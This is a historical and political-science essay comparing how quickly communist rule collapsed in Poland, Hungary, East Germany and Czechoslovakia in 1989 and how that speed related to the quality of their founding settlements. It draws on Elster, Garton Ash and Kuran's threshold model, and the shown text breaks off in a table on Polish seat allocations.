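# The speed of regime collapse and the quality of founding settlements in Eastern Europe after 1989

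## How fast each regime fell, and how to judge a founding settlement

In 1989 the communist parties that had ruled Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia since the 1940s lost power, with hardly any bloodshed. This took months of formal negotiation with the opposition in Poland and Hungary, and weeks or days of mass protest in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. All four countries then needed a founding settlement, the first set of rules and bargains that decides who governs after a regime falls, how those people get into office, and how anyone can change the rules later. It is not obvious that the hurried settlements were worse, partly because people mean several different things by both "fast" and "worse".

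### What the parties had to give up

A ruling communist party filled offices without competing for them. Ministers, judges, generals, newspaper editors and factory directors all held their posts with its approval, and this class of officials and managers was called the nomenklatura. The party ran the police and the secret police, controlled the press and directed an economy in which the state employed nearly everyone. Small allied parties sat in parliament and voted as the ruling party wished. The constitutions of these countries had a clause on the party's "leading role", and the other clauses mattered little. The political scientist Jon Elster wrote in *Constitutionalism in Eastern Europe* (1991) that Czechoslovakia's constitution had no power to constrain anyone's behaviour before 1989. Bozóki (2000) recounts in *The Roundtable Talks of 1989* that Hungary's opposition, knowing that the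 party held power, refused to negotiate with the government and insisted on negotiating with the party.

The Soviet army stood behind each party. Soviet troops put down a revolution in Hungary in 1956, and Soviet-led armies ended a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. The claimed right to intervene became known as the "Brezhnev doctrine", after the Soviet leader at the time. In Poland, the country's own army suppressed Solidarity, the independent trade union that had grown out of the strikes of August 1980, after General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law in December 1981. An article in The New York Review of Books, published before the collapse, pointed out that Moscow had hesitated for days over Hungary, months over Czechoslovakia, and more than a year over Poland.

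As long as the guarantee held, party officials could expect Moscow to rescue them, and their opponents had to limit their demands to what Moscow might accept. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, let it lapse. His foreign ministry's spokesman joked that a "Sinatra doctrine" had replaced it, under which each country did things its own way, as the British historian Timothy Garton Ash recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1999. But the Poles had to bargain first, in early 1989, when nobody could yet be sure that Soviet tanks would stay away.

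The bargaining took place in round table talks, formal negotiations in 1989 and 1990 between a communist regime and its opposition. Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia all held them, but the four cases were less alike than this suggests. Elster compares the talks using a model with four actors: hardliners and reformers in the regime, and moderates and radicals in the opposition. Reformers and moderates do the negotiating, and each can use the more extreme members of their own side as a threat ("if you insist on that, we can't hold them back"). Only the Polish talks had all four actors. The Hungarian talks had three, because the opposition kept the party from exploiting its divisions. Elster counts only one actor in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, the united opposition, and describes the result as a civilised and total capitulation by the regime.

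Bozóki makes the same distinction. In Poland and Hungary, the talks were the way out of the dictatorship. In Czechoslovakia and East Germany, the talks began after the dictatorship had in effect gone, and were about what would replace it. Political scientists call the way a regime ends its "mode of transition", and by that standard both of these regimes collapsed under protest, even though both countries also held round tables.

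### Ten years, ten months, ten weeks, ten days

People usually describe the difference in speed with the saying that the collapse took ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary, ten weeks in East Germany and ten days in Czechoslovakia. The saying is usually credited to Garton Ash, who also claims it himself. In *The Magic Lantern*, he describes making the quip to Václav Havel, the playwright who led the Czech opposition, in a Prague pub on 23 November 1989. Havel promptly called over an underground video team to film Garton Ash repeating it. Havel later used the line in interviews, and newspapers in Prague, Warsaw and the West picked it up.

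By 17 December, *The Curtain Rises* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) was reporting the joke as a comment "making the rounds in Eastern Europe", with no author and a new ending that gave Romania ten hours or ten minutes. *Czechoslovakia's Quiet Revolution*, in The Nation, reports it on a poster in Prague just before Christmas. Neither report contradicts Garton Ash, since a joke can easily lose its author in three and a half weeks, but the story of its origin rests on his own account.

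The figure of ten days for Czechoslovakia began as a forecast, which Garton Ash made on day seven of the revolution and qualified with "perhaps". When he left Prague on day nineteen, the revolution was by no means over, but people were still congratulating themselves on having done it in ten days. He attributes this to "the magic of round numbers". A report from Prague in The Spectator (1989), published on 2 December, made the same comparison without the tens, using only years, months, weeks and days. That version is more accurate. The dates follow.

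| | Poland | Hungary | East Germany | Czechoslovakia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised opposition from | 1976 | September 1987 | September 1989 | January 1977 |
| Talks open, or decisive protest begins | 6 February 1989 (talks) | 13 June 1989 (talks) | 9 October 1989 (march in Leipzig) | 17 November 1989 (march in Prague) |
| Party's monopoly ends | 12 September 1989 | 18 October 1989 | 1 December 1989 | 29 November 1989 |
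| First government without a communist leader | 12 September 1989 | 23 May 1990 | 12 April 1990 | 10 December 1989 for a communist minority in cabinet; the prime minister left the party in January 1990 |
| Founding election | 27 October 1991 | 25 March and 8 April 1990 | 18 March 1990 | 8–9 June 1990 |
| New constitution, or end of the state | 2 April 1997 | 18 April 2011 | 3 October 1990 (unification) | 31 December 1992 (split) |

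These dates show that the saying uses different kinds of starting point for different countries. Poland's ten years begin long before any talks. The Japan Times (2009) counts them from the first visit home of the Polish pope, John Paul II, in 1979, while Bozóki dates the start of Polish negotiation to August 1980. Czechoslovakia's ten days begin on the night riot police beat a crowd of students. If Czechoslovakia's collapse is counted from the start of organised dissent, as Poland's is, it took almost thirteen years. Poland's took seven months if counted from the event that set off its final stage.

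The counts for East Germany and Hungary also have different starting points. Ten weeks before 23 November was mid-September, when the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig were getting started. Ten months before that date was January, more than four months before Hungary's round table. The end points are inconsistent too, because East Germany's constitution still contained the leading role of the party on the day Garton Ash made the remark.

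### Three clocks

It is better to measure three periods separately. Preparation time is how long an organised opposition had existed before the regime began to give way. Collapse time runs from the opening of talks, or the first decisive protests, to the end of the ruling party's monopoly on power. Rule-making time starts when that monopoly ends and is measured twice, once to the founding election and once to a new constitution. The founding election here means the first fully free national parliamentary election.

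| | Poland | Hungary | East Germany | Czechoslovakia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | about 12 years | under 2 years | 1 month | almost 13 years |
| Collapse time | 7 months | 4 months | 7½ weeks | 12 days |
| Rule-making time, to the founding election | 25 months | 5 months | 3½ months | 6 months |
| Rule-making time, to a new constitution | 7½ years | 21½ years | none; the state ended after 10 months | none; the state ended after 3 years |

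Czechoslovakia had the most preparation and the shortest collapse time, but it took longer than Hungary or East Germany to hold a free election. Hungary held an election quickly but took the longest to write a new constitution. Only East Germany was quick by every measure. The familiar ranking, with Poland slow and Czechoslovakia fast, is therefore based only on collapse time.

Several of these numbers depend on judgement calls. The end of the party's monopoly is the hardest event to date. The date used here is when parliament removed the constitutional clause on the party's leading role or when a government without a communist leader took office, whichever came first. In three countries, parliament removed the clause first. In Poland, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Solidarity adviser, became prime minister months before parliament removed the clause in December. Using the December date would lengthen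 Poland's collapse time to nearly eleven months. Counting East Germany's collapse from the first Leipzig demonstrations instead of the big march of 9 October, which the security forces let pass, would add three to five weeks. Neither change would alter the order in which the countries rank by speed.

Which Polish election counts as the founding one is also arguable. Poles voted freely for a new upper house in June 1989 and for a president in late 1990. The lower house, which held most of the power, was not freely elected until 27 October 1991, the date that Monika Komaniecka-Łyp's *The elections of 4 June 1989* gives for the first fully free parliamentary vote. The ACE Project, a reference site on elections, describes the 1989 parliament as obsolete by 1990 and slow to set a date for new elections, because many members from the old regime had little chance of keeping their seats. Counting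 the presidential vote as the founding election would cut the 25 months to about 14, still far longer than anywhere else.

Preparation time is the roughest of the three. *The Previous Decade* (Kaliski, 2017) describes Poland's democratic opposition as increasingly active from 1976. Czechoslovakia's main dissident group, Charter 77, began as a human rights petition a few months later. The two movements had about the same number of years to prepare but differed greatly in size. Solidarity had some ten million members at its height, while Charter 77 had gathered perhaps two thousand signatures by 1989. The long Czechoslovak preparation produced a small group of experienced people who knew and trusted each other. The organisation they led, Civic Forum, was founded on 19 November 1989, two days after the beating of the students.

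The count for Hungary starts with the meeting at Lakitelek that launched the Hungarian Democratic Forum. Starting with an earlier meeting, at Monor in 1985, would double the figure. But that would not mean the negotiators had long experience in opposition. Bozóki found that only one in ten participants in Hungary's talks had done anything even moderately oppositional before 1989, such as signing a petition. East Germany had church-based peace and environmental groups through most of the 1980s, but no opposition body with a national following until New Forum appeared in September 1989.

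### What would make a settlement good

"Quality" needs the same treatment as speed, because a settlement can do well by one standard and badly by another.

The first thing to consider in judging a founding settlement is who took part, and the number of participants alone is a poor measure of how broad the group was. Hungary's talks involved 573 people. By Bozóki's count, about 90 percent of them were intellectuals or professionals and 87 percent were men. The actual negotiators came overwhelmingly from Budapest, since few others could afford to travel to parliament two or three times a week.

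People who take part in a founding settlement may also lack a mandate. Garton Ash writes that the leaders of Civic Forum chose themselves. On its second day, the Forum was writing to Presidents Bush and Gorbachev as a spokesman for the Czechoslovak public. The crowds seemed to agree that it spoke for them, but nobody had elected it. Bozóki makes the same point about Hungary, where no party to the talks had electoral legitimacy until March 1990.

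This is less damning than it sounds. *Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, Gargarella and colleagues) notes that elected assemblies have made every genuine modern constitution except France's of 1958, and that unelected bodies have often prepared the text. A self-appointed round table therefore has ample precedent if an elected body later gets a real chance to change its work, but is harder to defend if its stopgaps simply become the constitution.

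Elected constitution-makers may write rules to suit themselves. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, argued that specially convened assemblies should write constitutions because an ordinary parliament would favour parliaments. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, tested this by scoring several hundred constitutions on 21 possible powers of the legislature. Constitutions written by parliaments gave the legislature no more power than those written by special assemblies, but it was significantly weaker where the executive ran the process. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount call the result preliminary, and it is a simple comparison of averages, but it suggests that presidents and juntas are the greatest concern.

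Another criterion is internal coherence, meaning whether the rules fit together well enough for someone to govern by them. Coherence can conflict with participation. Ginsburg and colleagues cite a study of Kenya's constitutional conference, where more than 600 delegates and two separate drafting bodies seem to have made the text inconsistent.

People tend to judge a founding settlement first by how long its rules lasted, because that is easy to measure. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, put the average life of a national constitution since 1789 at about fifteen years, with a median of eight. They think long life is mostly good, because politicians and citizens need time to get used to rules and build habits around them. People can act together against a ruler who oversteps the limits only if they agree on where the limits are, and that familiarity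 takes years. Frequent rewriting also tempts whoever is in power to redesign institutions for short-term advantage. They also note that Thomas Jefferson thought each generation should be free of its predecessors' decisions, and that a constitution can outlive its usefulness and start to distort the politics it was supposed to serve.

Endurance alone is a poor test of a founding settlement, for reasons beyond Jefferson's. A constitution can last because nobody obeys it. Poland's Stalinist constitution of 1952 stayed in force, with amendments, for forty years, five times the median, and for most of that time it constrained nobody. A constitution can also last because it is too hard to change, in which case its mistakes last too. A short life, meanwhile, may be what its drafters intended. People adopt an interim constitution on the understanding that a permanent one will replace it, so if it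 survives for decades, something has gone wrong with the plan, even if the country is doing fine. It is also unclear how to judge a settlement that ended because the state did. East Germany's voters chose unification, and it would be odd to fault their founding settlement for allowing it.

The remaining test, probably the most important and the hardest to apply, is whether people could correct the rules without someone capturing them. Errors persist if the rules are too hard to change, but if changing them is too easy, the next government can rewrite them to keep itself in office. The standard safeguard is a supermajority rule, which requires more than a simple majority, often two thirds of the votes, to pass or change certain laws. It works as long as no single party holds that many seats. If the electoral system turns a bare majority of votes into two thirds of the seats, a single election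 can remove the protection, and the same rule then makes the winners' changes hard to reverse.

### Three guesses about haste

Elster's 1995 essay gives a reason to expect the speed of a regime's collapse to matter. Constitutions are for the long run, so people ought to write them in calm conditions, but the demand for a new one usually arises in a crisis, when fear and short-term bargaining take over. Without a crisis, however, people tend to lose the will to agree. Elster's examples are Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992, where constitution-making stalled because nothing urgently required it. He recommends a time limit, so that no group can get its way by delaying.

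Ginsburg and colleagues could date the start and finish of 148 constitution-making processes since 1789. The average took 16 months and the median ten, the same time East Germany had between the end of the party's monopoly and the end of the state. They suspect that both very fast and very slow cases cluster in non-democracies, because a rushed process leaves the public no time to organise and a very long one loses its attention. Their extremes include Romania in 1938, where the king promulgated a constitution about two weeks after a new cabinet announced it, and Myanmar, which took 17 years over its 2008 constitution. But a constitution written quickly can still last. American officials drafted the basic form of Japan's 1946 constitution in little more than a week, and it has been in force for over seventy-five years.

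Three hypotheses about 1989 can be tested against the cases. One is that haste leads to improvised rules. People without time to design rules use whatever is available, such as a foreign model, a compromise reached the night before, or the inherited constitution, meaning the communist-era text that stayed legally in force while the regime changed. If this is right, incoherence and miscalculation should be most common where there was least time to make rules. Finding just as much of both in Poland, which had more time, would count against it.

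Haste can also lead a new regime to put off its hardest choices, such as how to divide power between regions or nations, who gets state property, and whether to adopt lustration, the screening of people for past work with the secret police or the party. Delay is sometimes sensible because an elected parliament can decide later, but it can also make the problem worse. Elkins and colleagues suggest that Iraq's 2005 constitution may have worsened the conflict there by postponing most of the crucial decisions until after an election that the Sunni minority had no hope of winning. For each country, we need to check whether the parties lacked the time to decide or chose to wait.

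The remaining hypothesis is that haste gives power to whoever is already organised. A new party needs time to acquire candidates, offices, money and a name that voters recognise, so an early election should favour people who already have them when the regime falls. Those people may be the old rulers or, equally, the dissidents. Writing in 1999, Garton Ash attributed part of the post-communist parties' later electoral success to their nationwide activists and offices. Among the dissidents, people joined Civic Forum in its first week by personal recommendation, and the chairman filled committees by suggesting names, with no vote.

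Slow bargaining also rewards the organised. A party that negotiates its way out wants something in return, and Garton Ash thought that many of the nomenklatura got a start in private business, with capital from hastily privatised or misappropriated state property. If insiders did equally well in Poland, where the regime fell in seven months, and in Czechoslovakia, where it fell in twelve days, then the speed of the collapse does not explain their gains.

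## Why the later collapses were faster

The four collapses began one after another, and each took less time than the one before. A good explanation starts with what people in each country had learned by watching their neighbours. Failing economies and unpopular governments can't explain the increasing speed on their own, because Eastern Europe had had both for years, as Linz and Stepan point out in *Post-Communism's Prehistories* (1996). Czechoslovakia's regime, which fell fastest, had almost no foreign debt, according to Liebich in *The transition in East-Central Europe*.

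### Testing Moscow

Earlier Soviet leaders had risked very little by sending in troops. Linz and Stepan argue that the West let them crush Hungary's revolution in 1956 and build the Berlin Wall in 1961, and that they had no Western investment to lose because they didn't want any. An invasion would have ruined Gorbachev's plans to attract Western investment and cut military spending, which Linz and Stepan put at 23 percent of Soviet national output, more than three times the American share.

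In December 1988 Gorbachev promised the United Nations that he would withdraw much of the Soviet force in the region, but such a promise is hard to rely on until someone tests it. The Poles tested it first, and cautiously. Elster reports that the Solidarity negotiator Bronisław Geremek rejected completely free elections because he thought Moscow would find them too radical. Then Solidarity won all but one of the seats it could contest in June, and by August its adviser Mazowiecki was forming a government. In a 2009 essay for The New York Review of Books, Garton Ash quotes the diary of the Polish party leader, Mieczysław Rakowski, who recorded that Gorbachev had told him by telephone that a new round of martial law was impossible.

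The Polish election also showed other ruling parties that they could lose even under rules they had helped to write. Elster infers that this demoralised them immensely, which is plausible, but he gives no direct evidence. Fear of violence remained. On the day of the Polish vote, 4 June, the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, and Garton Ash believes the pictures made both reform communists and opposition leaders in Europe try harder to avoid a confrontation.

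The next test came from Hungary, through a chain of events that Elster learned of from the Polish scholar Wiktor Osiatyński. Hungary had begun to accept refugees from Romania, where the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was treating the Hungarian minority brutally. It asked the United Nations for money to look after them, and received it on condition that it signed the UN refugee convention. The convention conflicted with a treaty that obliged Hungary to hand over East Germans who tried to cross its border illegally. When thousands of East German holidaymakers arrived that summer hoping to leave for the West, Hungary followed the convention. In September it let them travel through Austria to West Germany, which regarded them as its own citizens. East Berlin protested that this broke the treaty, but Moscow ignored the protest. When Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, asked Gorbachev what he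 thought of the decision, Gorbachev replied that the Hungarians were "a good people".

East Germans were now leaving the country. More of them crowded into the West German embassy in Prague until the authorities let them go west too. Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations* attributes the anger of those who stayed to the growing number of refugees and to a leadership that would not consider reform. On 7 October, at the state's fortieth anniversary celebrations, Gorbachev told the East German leader, Erich Honecker, that life punishes those who come too late. Elster thinks people had good reason to fear Soviet intervention before that date, and that the fear faded quickly afterwards as successive mass rallies went unpunished. When the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, Gorbachev sent congratulations.

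The students who marched in Prague on 17 November could learn in a few evenings what the Poles, starting in February, had spent most of a year finding out. They had seen a communist party lose an election and hand over the government, and the most heavily guarded border in Europe open, and the Soviet army did not intervene in either case.

### Ten people and their thresholds

Soviet restraint made it possible for the regimes to fall, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of thousands of people who had stayed at home in September were on the streets in November. The best-known explanation comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who applied it to Eastern Europe in 1991. He had developed it earlier from the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989), a paper he presented at a conference in March 1988.

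Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from their public preference, which they let others see. He calls a difference between the two preference falsification. Suppose *x* is how strongly someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and *S* is the share of the population they expect to support it openly. Publicly supporting the opposition is then worth F(*S*) + N(*x*) to them, where F reflects how other people will treat them, which improves as the opposition grows, and N is the satisfaction of being honest about their views. Supporting the government is worth f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*). As *S* rises, supporting the opposition becomes more valuable and supporting the government less so, and the person's threshold is the value of *S* at which the two are equal. People who hate the regime more have lower thresholds.

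Kuran assumes that people choosing a side consider only what the choice will do to them personally. He leaves out the benefit of living under a better government because one person's support makes almost no difference to who wins.

In an example with ten people, each person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before he or she will join.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
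|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Town B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In Town A, person 1 protests alone. Everyone else needs to see at least two protesters before joining, so they all stay at home. In Town B, person 2 is slightly braver and joins person 1. Two protesters are enough for person 3 to join, three are enough for person 4, and so on until all ten people are in the square.

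The towns differ only in one person's threshold, which is one higher in the first town than in the second. Their average thresholds are 4.6 and 4.5, so even a perfectly honest opinion poll would hardly have told them apart. The example is a smaller version of one with a hundred people that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes his example and adds an odder case, in which every person in a town has a threshold of one. They are all eager to protest, but nothing happens because nobody will go first.

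Foreign news fits in easily. Suppose people in Town A hear that the Soviet army is staying in its barracks, and everyone with a threshold above zero lowers it by one. The list becomes 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8, and the whole town comes out. Bad information can do it too. After the police beat the students in Prague, Radio Free Europe wrongly reported that one of them had died, and Garton Ash thinks the report swelled the crowds of the first few days. (The student in question came home the following evening to a father who had heard that he was dead.)

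Granovetter's model probably makes the protests look more precarious than they were. Macy and Evtushenko reran it with people who usually act on their thresholds but sometimes join too early or too late. This small amount of randomness largely removed the extreme sensitivity to one person's threshold, because someone else would generally join by mistake and fill the gap. They also found that random early joiners can start a protest where the strict model predicts none, and that such effects grow with the size of the group.

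A more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe thresholds in advance. Kuran can explain why the revolutions surprised everyone, including the participants, but some set of thresholds will always fit after the event. Testing the idea requires looking at how actual crowds grew.

### Mondays in Leipzig

The best record of a growing crowd comes from Leipzig. East Germans had staged no mass protest since June 1953, when the regime put down an uprising of half a million people by force. Through the 1980s a small congregation met at St Nicholas' Church on Mondays to pray for peace. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* reports that about 1,200 people gathered there with banners on 4 September 1989. Three weeks later police blocked the way to the market, and the crowd went around them and marched on the ring road for the first time. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* puts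 that march at about 5,000 people and describes the police as evidently too surprised to intervene.

The decisive Monday was 9 October. The authorities had assembled 8,000 police, soldiers and secret police, and hospitals had orders to prepare beds. By the usual estimate, 70,000 people marched, and the security forces let them pass. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) puts peak turnout at more than 300,000 on 6 November, three days before the Wall opened.

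The fullest study of these marches, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), follows turnout and its political effects through 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991, grouped into five cycles. She treats them as an informational cascade, a process in which each person's action gives others evidence about something they cannot observe directly. In Kuran's model, people already know what they think of the regime, and they learn from a large crowd that it is safer to show it. For Lohmann, they also learn how bad the regime is. If a few known dissidents march, nobody learns much, but if thousands of moderate, cautious people turn out, others conclude that things must be worse than they had realised. Once this was public knowledge, the regime became unsustainable. The later marches revealed less and less, and they slowly died out.

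Lohmann's use of turnout has an advantage over asking people why they marched. In late 1990 a team led by the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp surveyed 1,300 Leipzigers, many of whom said they had believed their own participation made a difference. Lohmann doubts they would have given the same answers if the revolution had failed. She also uses a small model to show that people can protest without an inflated sense of their own importance. In the model, ten people can topple a regime if at least three of them act, and each weighs the personal drawbacks of protesting against the chance that their participation will be decisive. The same ten people, with the same grievances, could end up in any of three stable outcomes. In one nobody protests, in another each person protests with a probability of about 4 percent, and in the third with a probability of about 28 percent.

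Turnout figures can't fully separate Lohmann's explanation from Kuran's, because the risk was falling while information spread. On 17 October the party's newspapers carried their first plain report of a Leipzig march, a few lines praising both sides' restraint. Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025) dates the end of serious personal danger to that notice, and attendance rose sharply afterwards.

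The protests were also less spontaneous than either model might suggest. In *Networks of Dissent*, Buggle, Deter and Lange collected the career histories of more than 1,600 Protestant pastors and compared the ties between them with weekly records of protest in 645 East German towns and cities. If a pastor linked a town to one that had already protested, the chance of a protest there the following week rose by up to 4.9 percentage points. Protests were rare, so this was an increase of more than 60 percent. Politically minded pastors might have chosen rebellious towns, so the researchers also analyzed separately the ties formed in first jobs, which the church usually assigned. They estimate that without the network there would have been 380 protests over the ten weeks instead of 566. Many of the pastors had known each other for years before New Forum appeared.

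### Did the rulers simply give up?

Stephen Kotkin, a historian of the Soviet Union, put the rulers rather than the crowds at the centre of his explanation. In *Uncivil Society* (2009) he argued that the communist establishment brought down its own system, and that outside Poland the importance of the opposition is largely a fiction. He compared East Germany's end to a bank run. The state had borrowed heavily in Western currency, and at the end of October Honecker's successor, Egon Krenz, learned from a report he had commissioned that the country depended on capitalist credit to the greatest possible extent.

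Garton Ash, who had stood in the crowds in Warsaw, Budapest, Berlin and Prague, attacked the comparison to a bank run in The New York Review of Books. He pointed out that states can live with large debts for a long time, and that East Germany could have lasted for years if Moscow had been willing to prop it up. People in a bank run want only their own money back and have no leaders or plan for a better bank, whereas the crowds in Prague had Civic Forum and a nationwide general strike, and chanted for Havel to become president.

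Garton Ash is right about the debt, and Czechoslovakia's lack of debt strengthens his case. But a bank run is also a threshold process, in which depositors queue because others are queuing, so Kotkin's metaphor is closer to Kuran's model than the quarrel suggests. Party members hid their preferences too. East Germany's ruling party had about 2.3 million members and candidates. Many of them wanted change but would not take to the streets on their own initiative, according to research by Sabine Pannen cited in the Berliner Zeitung. Leaders who can't rely on their own party's members have little support left once crowds appear. The members' weak commitment and the growing crowds probably reinforced each other.

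Scholars also disagree about how complete the East German collapse was. In *A Very Orderly Retreat*, Dale writes that some call it regime collapse while others see rulers extricating themselves in stages, and he sides with the second group. In *Of ‘Raisins’ and ‘Yeast’*, he notes that there is also no consensus on how far groups such as New Forum led the street protests rather than merely benefiting from them.

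What the rulers had done before 1989 also mattered. Judy Batt compared the same four countries in *The End of Communist Rule in East-Central Europe* (1991) and found two routes to breakdown. Poland and Hungary tried to reform and failed, because half-measures were in many ways worse than none and reforms radical enough to fix the economy would have ended the party's power. Czechoslovakia and East Germany refused to reform because their leaders thought it incompatible with communist rule, and they collapsed totally and rapidly once Gorbachev's example challenged them and Soviet protection was gone. Reform did not save the Polish and Hungarian regimes, but it changed how they fell, since years of concessions had given party reformers and their opponents some practice in bargaining. The Czechoslovak leadership had instead offered its citizens consumer goods. Liebich notes that private car ownership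 there more than doubled between 1971 and 1989, while political reform stood still.

### A shared cause

Elster ranked the region's regimes by how repressive they had been. Among these four, Poland's was the mildest, then Hungary's, then East Germany's, with Czechoslovakia's after 1968 the harshest. This is also their order from slowest collapse to fastest. Elster warned that such a ranking may be close to meaningless, since oppression takes many forms. He also drew it up in 1991, when he already knew how each regime had ended. Still, the threshold model gives a reason to expect the match.

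Repression keeps organised opposition small, because joining is dangerous, and leads everyone else to hide what they think. Poland's rulers tolerated a powerful church, private farms and a fair amount of intellectual freedom, and Solidarity's millions of members had made their opposition public years before the talks. Hungary's government discreetly encouraged the Lakitelek meeting of 1987. In Czechoslovakia and East Germany, far more of the discontent stayed hidden. It then came into the open within weeks, in countries where hardly anyone had experience of running a political organisation.

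The speed of collapse was not random, which complicates every comparison between the fast and slow cases. If Czechoslovakia's founding settlement suffered because its new leaders had no party behind them, the twelve-day collapse in November did not create that weakness, because the opposition already lacked a mass organisation. Repression had prevented one from forming and had also helped to make the collapse sudden. At most, the speed of the collapse denied the opposition time to build a mass organisation, as Solidarity had done after the strikes of 1980.

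Speed is confounded with timing as well as repression. The faster collapses came later, when countries could copy earlier transitions. Elster notes that the Polish talks became a model for other countries, and that the Hungarian opposition was in contact with its Polish counterparts during its own talks. If borrowed experience offset some of the harm done by haste, a simple comparison of fast and slow cases would understate that harm. Four countries are too few to separate these influences statistically.

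Evidence from inside each country is more useful. If negotiators dropped a question because an election was weeks away, haste was to blame, but it may not have been if nobody was able to draft an answer. It also helps to look at how long each country spent making its new rules, because people had more control over that than over how long the collapse took. No one in Prague or East Berlin chose how quickly the old regime would fall, but negotiators there did choose when to hold the first free election.

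## Poland: a bargain made before either side knew its strength

Poland's negotiators had more time than any others in the region, and they agreed to postpone a fully free election until 1993. Under the agreement they signed on 5 April 1989, after two months of talks, the communist party would stay in charge until then, while a legal opposition sat in parliament and shared the blame for painful economic reforms. But both sides had misjudged how Poles would vote, and by September a Solidarity adviser was prime minister. Polish politicians spent much of the next eight years replacing the rules based on that mistake.

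### What each side wanted

The party agreed to negotiate because it could not reform the economy alone. It had sought approval in a 1987 referendum and lost under its own rule, which required a majority of all eligible voters, not just of those who turned out. General Jaruzelski, who led the party, was still calling the rule "stupid" more than a decade later. The political scientist Jacqueline Hayden interviewed him and most of the other senior communists involved for *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland* (2006), and nearly all of them gave the failure of economic reform as their main motive. Elster adds that the party needed Western credit, which it could not get unless Solidarity gave the government some democratic respectability.

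Strikes in the spring and August of 1988 gave both sides a reason to hurry. The strikers were relatively few, but they were young and had no experience of Solidarity in 1980. According to New Eastern Europe's *The Polish Round Table. A bird's-eye view*, the authorities considered the older opposition leaders predictable and feared that these newcomers would push them aside. The older leaders shared this fear. Jerzy Wiatr, a sociologist who negotiated for the party, thought it was "now or never" for Solidarity's chairman, Lech Wałęsa, and the people around him.

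Neither side was trying to end communist rule that year. According to Przystanek Historia's *June elections*, the ruling camp wanted to strengthen the system by bringing part of the opposition into it, and Solidarity's leaders wanted their union to be legal again.

Elster suggests stating the party's error in terms of three levels of Solidarity participation in politics. The first, *w*, is the least that would satisfy Western governments. The second, *s*, is the least that Solidarity's members would accept without feeling that their leaders had sold out. The third, *p*, is the most that the party could allow without endangering its monopoly. The party believed that *w* < *s* < *p*, which would have left room for a deal anywhere between *s* and *p*. In fact, *w* < *p* < *s*, so anything that Solidarity's members could accept was more than the party's monopoly could survive.

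### Threats, warnings and lions

Poland had all four of Elster's actors. The reformers were Jaruzelski and his interior minister, General Czesław Kiszczak. The hardliners included much of the party's Central Committee and the official trade unions, which did not want to compete with Solidarity. In January 1989 Jaruzelski, Kiszczak and the defence minister got the Central Committee to accept the talks by threatening to resign, a threat Kiszczak later described as a trick. In the opposition, the moderates were Wałęsa and advisers such as Geremek and Mazowiecki. The radicals were the young strikers and groups such as Fighting Solidarity, which Komaniecka-Łyp lists among the organisations that boycotted the June election.

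Elster distinguishes the threats such people exchange from their warnings. "If you do that, I will make my allies act" is a threat, while "If you do that, my allies will act" is a warning, because the speaker claims not to control what the allies do. Some warnings are disguised threats, made by people who will in fact give the order. Others are true only because the speaker made them true. Elster's example is a person who warns someone that going that way will wake a lion, after putting the lion there the night before.

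On 27 January, ten days before the round table opened, the two sides met for almost eleven hours at Magdalenka, outside Warsaw. Solidarity wanted the state to register it in one step, as a national union, but the party wanted it to rebuild from the factories up. In the transcript that Hayden reproduces, Lech Kaczyński, a lawyer for Solidarity and much later Poland's president, said in what amounts to a threat that without one-step registration the government would have no partner for a very long time. One of the party's negotiators warned in reply that the official unions were furious and had stayed away, and that this was no pretence. Władysław Frasyniuk, also of Solidarity, warned that delay would help inexperienced activists who had risked nothing under martial law but now talked like radicals. Wałęsa said that he couldn't promise an end to strikes without an organisation capable of stopping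 them.

The party agreed to registration on condition that the rest of the deal went through. Both sides' warnings were believable because each leadership feared its own followers, and this probably helped.

Nobody could verify the threat of Soviet intervention. Elster points out that when the communists warned that the Soviets would come, they might have meant that the party itself would invite them in. Solidarity couldn't tell, and Geremek's refusal to ask for completely free elections shows how seriously its negotiators took the danger. The party's guarantees were also meant to reassure Moscow. Jaruzelski told Hayden that he went there at the end of April and assured Gorbachev that the reserved seats and his own presidency would keep socialism safe. This account is convenient for Jaruzelski, but it fits what Solidarity believed at the time.

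### Eight seats short

The round table opened on 6 February with working groups on the economy, political reform and trade unions. The negotiators settled the hardest questions in private at Magdalenka. They reserved 65 percent of the seats in the lower house, the Sejm, for the party and its allies, and opened the other 35 percent to competition. They created an upper house, the Senate, with 100 freely elected members. The two houses would jointly elect a president by simple majority, and everyone understood that they would elect Jaruzelski. The Sejm could override the Senate by a two-thirds vote.

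Of the 299 reserved seats, the communist party took 173, the United Peasant Party 76, the Democratic Party 27 and three small Catholic groups 23. The last column of the table leaves out the 103 seats of the Peasant and Democratic parties, to show how much depended on those two allied parties.

| Decision, if every member votes | Votes needed | Guaranteed bloc (299) | Bloc without the two allied parties (196) |
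|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law in the Sejm | 231 of 460 | 68 to spare | 35 short |
| Elect the president | 281 of 560 | 18 to spare | 85 short |
| Override the Senate | 307 of 460 | 8 short | 111 short |

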